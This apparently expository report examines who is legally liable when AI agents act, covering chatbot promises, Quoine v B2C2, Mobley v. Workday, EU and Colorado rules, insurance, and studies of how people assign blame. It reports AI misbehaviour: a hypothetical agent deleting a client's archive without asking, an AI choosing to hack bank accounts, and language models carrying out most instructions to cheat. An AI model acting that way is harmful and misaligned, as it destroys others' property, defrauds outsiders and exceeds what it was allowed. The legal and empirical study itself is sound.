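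Consumer protection agencies can also intervene. In KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, Katie Hass, who heads Utah's consumer protection division, warned that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices.

The nearest American ruling on purchases by AI agents concerns access to computers. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI agent that can log into a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a judge barred the agent from Amazon's site, though the order never took effect. *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August. The anti-hacking statute covers access by a person, and the court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". It therefore concluded that the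 user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers.

If the user did the accessing, it is easy to conclude that the user also did the buying. But the judges relied partly on the fact that Comet's instructions passed through the user's own device, so a court might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on a company's servers. The judges also left Amazon free to sue for breach of its terms of service. The law firm ZwillGen quotes the court's remark that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on allocating responsibility for AI agents.

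### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

People usually can't enforce a deal if they knew the other side was mistaken about its terms. With a human negotiator, a court can ask what the negotiator knew. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered when programs had made the deal.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's buy and sell orders, so those orders stopped. The exchange's software then wrongly classified two customers trading on borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Almost all the remaining sell orders came from B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether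 for times when the market was empty. The usual rate at the time was about 0.04. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12 bitcoins.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because B2C2 knew or should have known that the buyers had made a mistake. The court accepted that contracts had formed even though no human knew of them. Because both sides' programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the majority looked at Boonen's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and meaning to profit from that.

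The judges found that he hadn't. He had included the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". The buyers were also mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the price, which the programs had set exactly as designed. Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2.

The test includes what people learn after the program is written. If Boonen had discovered the fault and left the program running to exploit it, his knowledge would have counted.

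The court tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, and language models aren't deterministic in practice. Nobody at the travel company wrote a rule that produces a $600 refund, so there may be no programmer's intention to examine. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* identifies whose mental state matters as an unanswered question. A court could look at the people who configured the agent and watched its results. A company that saw its sales agent repeatedly exploit customers' typing errors, and left it running, would fit the part of the test about later knowledge. That part would be harder to apply to a company that never checked the results.

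The instrument rule creates a problem when a contract contains an obvious mistake. Agency law generally treats what a human agent knows as known to the principal, so a firm can't use an employee to take advantage of such a mistake and then plead ignorance. But an AI agent treated as a tool has no knowledge to attribute to the firm. Critics of the trial ruling, quoted by the appeal judges, objected that if only actual knowledge at the time of contracting counted, anyone who trades by algorithm would be protected, however glaring the error.

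### The $600 refund

The travel company's customer first has to show that the promise was the company's, which should be fairly easy. The company set up the chat service to answer customers, and nothing in the chat window showed that the service lacked authority over refunds. The company can't rely on a policy that only its staff had seen, any more than Edison's company could. Publishing the policy elsewhere on the website might not help either, if a court followed *Moffatt*.

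The customer must also show that the promise was enforceable. American courts generally don't enforce a promise unless the other side gave something in return or relied on it. If the customer had already come home and asked for money back, even a manager's promise of $600 might not be binding. If the agent offered $600 for cancelling the trip and the customer cancelled, there was a bargain and the company owes the money. If the customer bought another holiday relying on the promise, a claim like Moffatt's could recover the resulting loss, which might be more or less than $600. If a manager reads the chat and lets the customer cancel on those terms, the company has accepted the deal through a person.

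Now suppose the customer knew that the promise was a mistake, because an employee had explained on the phone that morning that the ticket was not refundable and that no exceptions were possible. The customer then tried the chat service, got a different answer and cancelled at once. If a human clerk had given that answer, the customer would lose, because someone who knows that a clerk lacks authority cannot claim to have reasonably believed otherwise. The result should be the same with software, because a customer who knows that the company does not mean to make an offer cannot create a contract by accepting it.

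*Quoine* gives the customer one possible reply, though a weak one. The customer could argue that the company wrongly assumed its agent would follow the policy, which is a mistake about how a system works and not about the terms of the deal. But B2C2's programmer knew nothing of the buyers' mistake, whereas this customer was told the policy a few hours earlier and took advantage of the error.

Between these cases, the size of the promise and how the customer obtained it matter. A $600 refund on a $900 trip looks like ordinary customer service, but a $6,000 refund does not, nor does one the customer obtained by typing that managers had suspended the policy. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science and Technology Law, describes a shop whose chatbot issued a code for 80% off. The customer paid a deposit on a large order, and the owner refunded it and cancelled the sale.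 Had the customer sued, the shop could have argued that nobody would expect a business to sell at a fifth of its price.

A notice in the chat window that only staff can approve refunds would protect the travel company better than the hidden instruction, because it would change what customers could reasonably believe. Staff would then have to approve the refunds.

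## Which company counts as the sponsor

When the copywriter writes a city guide, the travel company is plainly the sponsor because it sets the task, pays the wages and can dismiss the writer. The work-made-for-hire rule assumes a single hirer like this. The travel company's AI agent has no single hirer, since the company's staff choose the agent's tasks, a vendor built it, and a third company trained the model it runs on.

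Copyright needs one clear owner, and the companies can name one in advance by contract. Compensation for the agent's mistakes doesn't need a single sponsor. The client whose archive disappeared wasn't a party to the contract between the travel company and the vendor, and is better off with several companies to sue. The law still has to decide which companies owe the client money, and who bears the loss if one of them can't pay.

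### Workers with two masters

Courts faced a similar problem long before AI, when one business lent a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), the board that ran Liverpool's docks hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, who load and unload ships. The driver carelessly injured a man. The hire contract said that the driver would be the stevedores' servant, but the House of Lords still held the board liable. The stevedores could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the controls, and the accident came from how he worked them. The two businesses could use the clause to divide the loss between themselves, but it didn't determine whom the injured man could sue.

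The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909). A winch operator employed by an oil company was doing work for a stevedore when he lowered a load at the wrong moment and hit a longshoreman. The operator took signals from the stevedore's men, but the Court treated these as information he needed for the job rather than orders from a new employer, so the oil company had to pay.

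On this reasoning, the vendor would be the agent's master. The travel company tells the agent which storage to tidy, but the agent's training and the vendor's settings largely determine how it decides that a folder is obsolete. However, the travel company also writes some of the agent's instructions and chooses what it may delete, whereas the stevedores had no comparable power over the crane driver.

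A court may not have to choose a single company. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate supplied by a labour firm crawled through some ducting in a factory and broke the sprinkler system, which flooded the building. Two men from different firms were supervising him, and either could have stopped him. The English Court of Appeal held both firms vicariously liable and split the cost equally. In the United States, the comments on section 7.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency favour placing liability on the employer in the better position to prevent the injury. Under those comments, an employer is in that position if it has the right to control the worker, and both employers may have that right.

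Employment law has a related idea, the joint employer. In *Bonnette v. California Health and Welfare Agency* (1983), disabled people directed the daily work of the carers who came to their homes, while the state and its counties paid for it. The Ninth Circuit asked who could hire and fire the carers, who controlled their schedules and conditions, who set their pay and who kept their records. It held the state and counties jointly responsible for the carers' minimum wage.

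The travel company and the vendor can each switch the agent off. The travel company decides when it works, the vendor may hold the logs, and nobody pays the agent. If software could have employers, a court would probably find that the agent had two. But the borrowed-employee cases involve careless human workers, so they don't resolve the objection that an AI agent cannot commit a wrong. They are more useful for working out which company controlled the step that failed.

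### Deployer, developer, or whoever could have prevented it

The case for making the deploying firm pay is that it chose the task. The travel company decided to give software access to its clients' files and saved the cost of a clerk. It is also the company that the client knows and can easily find. But the travel company cannot inspect the model and may never have seen a safety test, which weakens the case.

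Developers shaped the agent's behaviour, and they can fix a fault for every customer at once. The staff review described earlier costs the travel company $800 each time. Suppose the vendor could spend $200,000 to build a step that lists every file and asks for confirmation before deleting anything. Spread over 1,000 customers, that is a one-time cost of $200 each. If nobody holds the vendor liable, it has less reason to spend the money. But the vendor doesn't know that a folder called Old Drafts contains a client's only copy of its bookings, and it cannot make the travel company keep backups.

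Computing scholars call this the many hands problem. Helen Nissenbaum borrowed the term in 1996 from Dennis Thompson, who had applied it to public officials. Kolt points to later work suggesting that companies may create the problem deliberately when they arrange their supply chains. He doubts that liability should be divided according to blame, because every company involved can point to the agent's autonomy. So he prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it.

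Kolt's two considerations can point to different companies. In the archive case, the vendor could have added the confirmation step, and the travel company could have kept backups and withheld the right to delete. The model company might have far more money than either, but would have known nothing about the client's files. Kolt doesn't rank the considerations. If resources alone were enough to make a company liable, the model company would end up insuring every business that used its model, including the careless ones. It seems better to decide who is liable by who could have prevented the harm, and to consider resources only when the client collects damages.

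Kolt also sees a problem with the standard of care. Agency law sets a higher standard for agents with special skill, which suggests that an AI agent built for one field should meet a higher standard than a general one doing the same work. Well-funded developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave the market to smaller companies whose products are less safe and who are less able to pay damages.

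### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on a vendor's liability concerns hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment platform. He was turned down every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

The federal discrimination statutes mainly bind employers, and Workday wasn't going to employ Mobley. But they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on those words in her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. She held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, and that rejecting applicants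 is such a function. It made no difference that Workday allegedly rejected them with software rather than human reviewers. The agent in this theory is Workday, a legal person. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes the court as treating the AI system as the agent, but that would have given Mobley no new defendant to sue.

Workday argued that "any agent" only makes employers liable for their agents and doesn't make the agents themselves liable. Lin replied that Workday had raised the point too late and that the text contradicted it. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a tool it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers knowing. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so without agent liability, apparently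 nobody would be liable for it in that case.

This is a strong argument for holding the vendor liable, though Mobley's own case is now about effects. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

At common law an agent acts subject to the principal's control, yet Lin counted it in Mobley's favour that Workday's customers were not alleged to control its tools tightly, since otherwise suing the customers would have been enough. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, tries to reconcile this reasoning with the common-law rule. Under the Restatement, someone can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control their professional judgment, and an unused right to control still counts. Chang argues that Workday's customers have handed over the decisions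 but kept the power to take them back, because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract.

A boundary is still necessary, or every software company would be an agent. Lin's example of a mere tool was a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to sort workers by birthdate and remove those over forty. Chang draws the boundary by how much the product influences the decision. A database that doesn't score candidates has no influence, and software that rejects people before anyone reads their files has a great deal. Products that only recommend candidates fall in between, and Chang would ask whether recruiters ever depart from the recommendations. Someone who publishes a model that an employer downloads and runs itself is not an agent, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher.

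Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action in May 2025, so other applicants could be told about the case and join it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the bar at that stage is low, and that employers usually ask the court to reverse the decision once both sides have exchanged evidence. According to Chang, Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period.

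In June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss claims against Workday under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report her view that an agent's liability under that law does not depend on its customers' liability, because the agent answers for its own part in the conduct. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports Workday's response that its tools make no hiring decisions and consider only qualifications. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

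Workday made two filings on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both. One opposes class actions on behalf of potentially millions of applicants, and the other asks Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. It also says that applicants report the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

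No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or that Workday was in fact an agent. Lin's 2024 ruling took Mobley's allegations as true, as judges must at that stage. Evidence may also be hard to obtain. Law360 reports that in June the judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege. Kolt's criterion relies partly on who had access to safety tests, so it is weaker if the company can keep the results from the court.

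Even if Mobley wins, his theory will not help the client with the deleted archive, because it depends on statutes that bind employers and expressly include their agents. The client can sue the vendor for its own negligence without showing that the vendor was anyone's agent. The theory matters most where a statute binds only one kind of company and that company has delegated the regulated decision. California adopted a similar approach in its employment regulations in October 2025. They define an agent as anyone who exercises a function "traditionally exercised by the employer" on its behalf, including through an automated decision system.

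### The European rule on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even without proof that it was careless. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release.

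Several companies can be liable to the same victim. The maker of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of any defective component that the product's manufacturer built in, so both the agent's vendor and the model company could be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer can be liable too. Article 12 makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them.

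The directive also addresses the secrecy that complicates Mobley's case. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

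Deploying firms are mostly outside these rules. A company that only uses an agent isn't a manufacturer, although a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become one. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier but abandoned it in 2025. A claim that a European deploying firm was careless therefore depends on national law.

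The directive also protects only individuals, and only against injury, property damage and the loss of data they don't use for professional purposes. If the travel company's agent deleted a family's holiday photographs, the family might have a claim against the vendor, but a business client that lost its booking archive would have none under the directive.

### Colorado divides the fault

In 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that deals more with how companies divide responsibility than with their duties to the victim. Under section 6-1-1707, as Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, a court divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The section covers claims under the state's discrimination law about consequential decisions that automated technology materially influenced. It would fit a case like Mobley's if he had also sued the employers.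 A jury might find the vendor 70% at fault for building a biased score and an employer 30% at fault for never checking it.

Colorado divides liability by relative fault, so the deploying firm isn't responsible for everything the agent does and can show that the developer caused most of the trouble. But the parties have to prove who did what inside a product that only the developer can examine. And if each company owes the victim only its own share, as is usually the case under Colorado's general rule on shared fault, nobody covers the developer's share if it becomes insolvent.

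California's AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, likewise leaves each company free to blame the others.

### What the client collects

Suppose a jury puts the client's loss from the deleted archive at $100,000. It finds the client 10% at fault for keeping no copy, the travel company 40% for giving the agent deletion rights it didn't need, and the vendor 50% for shipping the agent without a confirmation step. The vendor is bankrupt and has no assets or insurance.

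In most American states, the client's 10% share of the fault reduces its claim to $90,000, of which the travel company's share is $40,000 and the vendor's is $50,000. If each company owes only its own share, the client collects $40,000 from the travel company and nothing from the vendor, so it bears $60,000 of the $100,000 loss. Under joint and several liability, the client collects the whole $90,000 from the travel company, which may then claim $50,000 from the vendor but is unlikely to recover much of it.

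Some states have adopted rules in between, such as imposing joint and several liability only on a defendant whose fault exceeds a threshold, often 50%. The travel company's fault is below that. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute from 1977, divides an uncollectable share among the other parties at fault, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. The client and the travel company were at fault in a ratio of 10 to 40, so the client absorbs $10,000 of the vendor's $50,000 and the company $40,000. A few states keep the older rule that a victim with any fault at all recovers nothing.

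| Rule | The travel company pays | The client bears |
|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several liability only above 50% fault | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Vendor's unpaid share divided between the others | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Any fault by the victim bars the claim | $0 | $100,000 |

When a rule has a threshold, one more percentage point of responsibility can greatly increase what a company owes. If the jury had put the travel company at 50% and the vendor at 40%, the travel company would owe $50,000 under the rule in the third row. At 51% and 39%, it would owe $90,000.

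The main objection to joint and several liability is that it can ruin someone who did very little. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a rich defendant who is 1% at fault and a poor one who is 98% at fault. The victim, also 1% at fault, can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. A model company in that defendant's position would have good reason to refuse small vendors as customers.

The objection is weaker when it comes from the travel company. The company chose the vendor, and could have asked about the vendor's finances, insisted on insurance or bought from somebody else, while the client had no say. Somebody has to bear the bankrupt vendor's $50,000, and the travel company was better able than the client to avoid that risk. Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception along these lines, which would keep joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI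 without reasonable care.

### Contracts and insurance

The law determines which company must compensate the client, but the companies can shift that cost between themselves. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover certain losses of the other. Chang notes that Workday, which has more than ten thousand customers, already negotiates such clauses with them, and argues that this answers the fear that agent liability would paralyse the software industry.

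An indemnity works best when both sides can bargain. A large employer may get a substantial one, but when a travel company buys an agent by clicking through standard terms, those terms often limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid in the past year. If the fees were $12,000, the travel company would recover at most that much of the vendor's $50,000 share, and it might recover nothing if the vendor were bankrupt.

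As with the crane driver's contract, none of this affects an outsider's claim. The European directive also forbids contract terms that exclude or limit a company's liability to the injured person. The archive client is in a weaker position than an outsider, because its own contract with the travel company may cap the damages it can recover.

Insurance is the better protection against a vendor's failure, but insurers haven't settled how to treat agents. Li, an actuary, sorts possible accidents by the policy that might cover them. An agent leaking its login details to another company's service falls under cyber insurance. An agent misreading an inbox and sending a binding settlement offer to the wrong person falls under errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. When two agents swap confidential details about their owners' clients, both policies might apply. The deleted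 archive could also fall under either, so a firm with only one of them might find out too late that it had the wrong one.

Pricing the cover is harder because, as Li points out, an agent's records can be thin and it may behave differently when given the same task twice. An underwriter therefore struggles to tell what went wrong last time and how likely it is to happen again. Some insurers may prefer to exclude the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies.

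If the vendor had a policy that covered the deletion, the choice between liability rules would matter much less. Liability policies commonly provide that the insurer must still pay if the insured company goes bankrupt. The vendor's insurer would then owe the $50,000, and the client would collect $90,000 even in a state where each company owes only its own share. A travel company in a state with joint and several liability has the most to gain from checking that the vendor has such a policy before buying the agent.

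## How people divide blame and credit when an AI acts

An imagined jury set the percentages that decided how much the archive client could collect. Real jurors would have to divide the fault themselves, and some might want to assign a share to the AI agent, which the law does not allow. The client's compensation would then depend on which party they assigned that share to instead.

### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

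Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment on this in November 2026, with 199 American adults acting as jurors. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance to avoid choosing an analysis to suit the results.

Each participant read two of four short cases in which a generative AI system played some part in someone losing $100,000. The cases concerned a faked kidnapping call, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked novel and deleted business data. The data case resembles that of the travel company's archive. A restaurant owner shared a web server with a neighbour who sold electronics, and asked an AI to fix the restaurant's slow website. The server was full, so the AI deleted old files without asking. Most of them belonged to the neighbour, who had ignored two emails recommending backups.

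The defendants in each case were a "deployer", the company that developed and offered the AI, and a "user", the person who gave it instructions. These labels are an awkward fit for a firm that runs an agent. The restaurant owner counts as a user, but he put the AI to work in his own business, so he is in the same position as the travel company. The study's deployer is closer to the agent's vendor.

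Participants learned that legal fault means a careless act that caused a foreseeable harm. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI. Next, the researchers told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Finally, participants learned how particular liability rules turn fault into payments, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed who would pay.

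About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so more often when the AI company had helped cause the harm. One participant gave 65% of the fault to the AI that deleted the files and put no separate blame on the company, because "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

Three participants who read about the leaked novel started with the same division, but each moved the AI's 15% differently:

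| Division of fault | Victim | AI company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | none |
| Another raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | none |
| Another moved it to the victim and the user, and took some from the company too | 25% | 30% | 45% | none |

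Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame reaches the victim or the user. By a strict measure, the company should absorb the AI's whole share, as in the second row. Participants blamed the AI in 97 judgments, and in 71 of them (73%) the victim's or the user's share rose by more than a small margin. A looser measure counts only blame that leaks beyond the proportional division in the third row. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

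The right measure depends on what the AI resembles. If it is like an employee, the company should take on the AI's whole share, as an employer does. If it is like a bankrupt defendant, the analogy supports reallocating its share in proportion, which is what American courts and statutes usually do when they reallocate a missing share. Nguyen and colleagues use the strict measure as a reference point without committing to it.

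The 73% also overstates how often blame shifts away from the sponsor, since some of it went to users like the restaurant owner, who may count as sponsors themselves. The figures for victims avoid that problem, because the victim is not responsible for the AI under any theory of sponsorship. The victim's share rose in 40 of the 97 judgments, and rose above its proportional level in 13 of 95.

Judges cannot easily use the employer rule to correct this. A judge can add an employee's share of the blame to the employer's because the jury writes both down. The verdict form has no line for an AI agent, so jurors have to add its share to the firm's in their heads, and the judge cannot see whether they did.

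The division of blame can affect how much the victim collects. If each defendant owes only its own share of the $100,000 and the user has no money, the victim collects $55,000 from the company under the division in the second row, but only $30,000 under the one in the last row.

### Would jurors bend the facts to get the victim paid?

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that, when a liability rule has a threshold such as 51% fault, jurors who knew how their percentages would affect the victim's compensation would adjust them to help the victim. Learning about a threshold rule made participants only 3.9 percentage points more likely to end on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6. None of the four rules had a clear effect on its own.

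Only ten of 258 judgments crossed a threshold after participants learned of it, and one of those changes disadvantaged the victim. The participants who made these changes did not mention the money. One cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to allow compensation, and repeated their earlier explanation almost word for word. Another raised a company's fault from 10% to 51% on the assumption that it had led the user to think the data was safe, though the case description did not include this.

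The researchers take this as support for their proposed exception on joint and several liability, since jurors seem unlikely to invent fault in an innocent company to get the victim paid. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for toxic spills. Under the division in the last row of the table, the proposal would let the victim collect $75,000 from the company even if the user had no money. The victim would still not recover the $15,000 that the participant had shifted onto them, and the researchers concede that the proposal does nothing when blame shifts only to the victim.

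A real trial could turn out differently, because the participants all had university degrees, read only a paragraph about each case and decided alone. Real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other, and a victim's lawyer would have days to explain why a company should be held responsible for what its software does. The leakage figures also come from only 74 people.

### Blame follows whoever chose the means

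People blame an AI more when it decides how to do the job. In Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, British and American participants read about an AI that hacked into bank accounts. They rated how much the AI and its user were to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, they gave the user 87 and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had decided to hack, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74. The ratings barely changed when the AI also chose the goal.

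In the travel company's case, this suggests that people would blame the employee who typed "delete the folder called Old Drafts" more than the one who typed "free up some space". Courts applying the control test can reach a similar result, since they also ask who chose the means.

But blaming the AI doesn't necessarily excuse the people around it. Users who had asked for something innocent were still rated 50. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants judged the developer a major cause of the harm. They then rated the user as less of a cause, but their ratings of the AI didn't fall. An older study, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), found that people who stressed the AI's agency blamed its developers more, while those who rejected the idea of blaming a machine tended to blame developers less.

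Separate ratings may therefore give a more hopeful picture than a verdict form. The ratings measure anger, which has no fixed total, but a jury has to divide exactly 100% of the blame, so a larger share for one party means a smaller share for another.

Participants also judge people and machines differently. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even for the same act. Earlier results were mixed. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found no general difference in blame between AI agents, humans and corporations, while experiments on self-driving cars gave conflicting results.

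### The moral crumple zone

The employee who supervises an agent may get more blame than they deserve. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Investigators later learned that managers had ignored weeks of trouble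 with a clogged pipe and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

Elish found a similar pattern after an Air France plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. But people who have watched a machine for hours are bad at suddenly taking control.

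Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the public learned that its software was at fault. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the story came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that an operator is most likely to become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, when an accident makes the news at once and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

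Offices that use AI agents create many chances to blame the wrong person. Suppose a travel company makes an employee approve every deletion. At the end of the day, the agent sends a list of 300 folders that includes a client's archive, and the employee clicks "approve". The company would pay the client, because the employee was careless at work. But managers and colleagues could still blame the employee, who could lose the job over a review that nobody could have done properly.

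Elish wrote about public perceptions of a few famous accidents, which cannot show how common it is for people to blame the nearest human. The newer experiments support her only in part. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the user's share rose in 48 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, but beyond its proportional level in only 16 of 95. Carro and Lagnado's participants saw the user as less of a cause when the story included the developer. People may blame the nearest human partly because the account they hear leaves out everyone else.

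### Acting through a go-between

Sponsors can also deliberately deflect blame by acting through an intermediary. In the laboratory games in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011), one player could keep money from a poorer one, and an observer could punish that player. Observers punished less when the transaction went through an intermediary, even one who only passed it on. People also rewarded charitable giving less when an intermediary was more prominent.

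*Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* describes a version of the game in which delegating left the intermediary with no fair option. Selfish players who delegated still received less punishment and earned more, while the intermediary received more punishment. An AI agent might look like an ideal intermediary because it can take the blame without suffering from it.

Recent experiments suggest that involving a machine in a decision doesn't reduce blame more than involving a person does. In Leib, Köbis and Soraperra's *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), evaluators could pay to punish people who had actually behaved selfishly. People who had followed selfish advice received milder punishment than people who had received no advice, and it made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. However, evaluators held people more responsible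 when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants found an unfair split of money even less acceptable when a machine made it on someone's behalf than when a human did.

Leib and colleagues studied advice, and the 2026 paper measured approval rather than punishment, so neither study directly replicates Coffman's. Still, they make it seem less likely that a firm could escape blame simply by saying that software made the decision.

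The person giving instructions may still feel less responsible, and so behave worse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so lying earned money. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine, the honest share fell as the instructions became vaguer:

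- about 75% when they had to write the exact rule for each roll
- about 50% when they chose examples for the machine to learn from
- about 15% when they only set a dial between accuracy and profit

The last figure may exaggerate the problem, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But people could use the dial to profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat.

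When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat no more than they asked humans to in the die-roll game, and only slightly more in a tax-reporting game. Humans and machines differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while language models carried out about 60% to 95%. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates probably do not describe current agents. Adding explicit prohibitions to the user's instructions stopped the models more effectively than general reminders about fairness.

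A human clerk who refuses a dishonest order protects outsiders from the employer, and a firm that replaces the clerk with an obedient agent removes that protection. Together, the dial experiment and Carro and Lagnado's results also suggest that a manager who tells an agent only to maximise profit may get more dishonest behaviour than one who writes out the rules, and may be blamed less for it. This is an inference, because the two teams used different tasks and different people.

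### Less credit for the person using AI

In 2023 Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed that generative AI creates a credit–blame asymmetry. People who use it for something good deserve less credit because they contribute less effort and skill, but people who use it carelessly deserve as much blame as they would without it. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the public agrees, with 1,802 participants in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore.

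Participants read about Robin, who wrote a blog post by hand, with a standard language model, or with a personalised model trained on Robin's own earlier writing, then skimmed and published it. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. On a scale of 0 to 100, Robin received 25 fewer points of credit for using a standard model than for writing by hand in the United States, 19 fewer in Britain and 12 fewer in China. A programming error invalidated the comparison in Singapore.

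Although credit fell, blame stayed about the same in the United States and China and rose by 11 points in Britain. One American participant said that publishing something under your name makes it your responsibility, however you made it. Robin received more blame than credit even when writing by hand, but the researchers warn that the two scales may not be comparable.

Using the personalised model restored most of the credit. Participants reasoned that the output drew on Robin's own earlier work. Earp and colleagues suggest that authors might also find it easier to claim legal rights over such output, though American copyright law gives little support for such claims.

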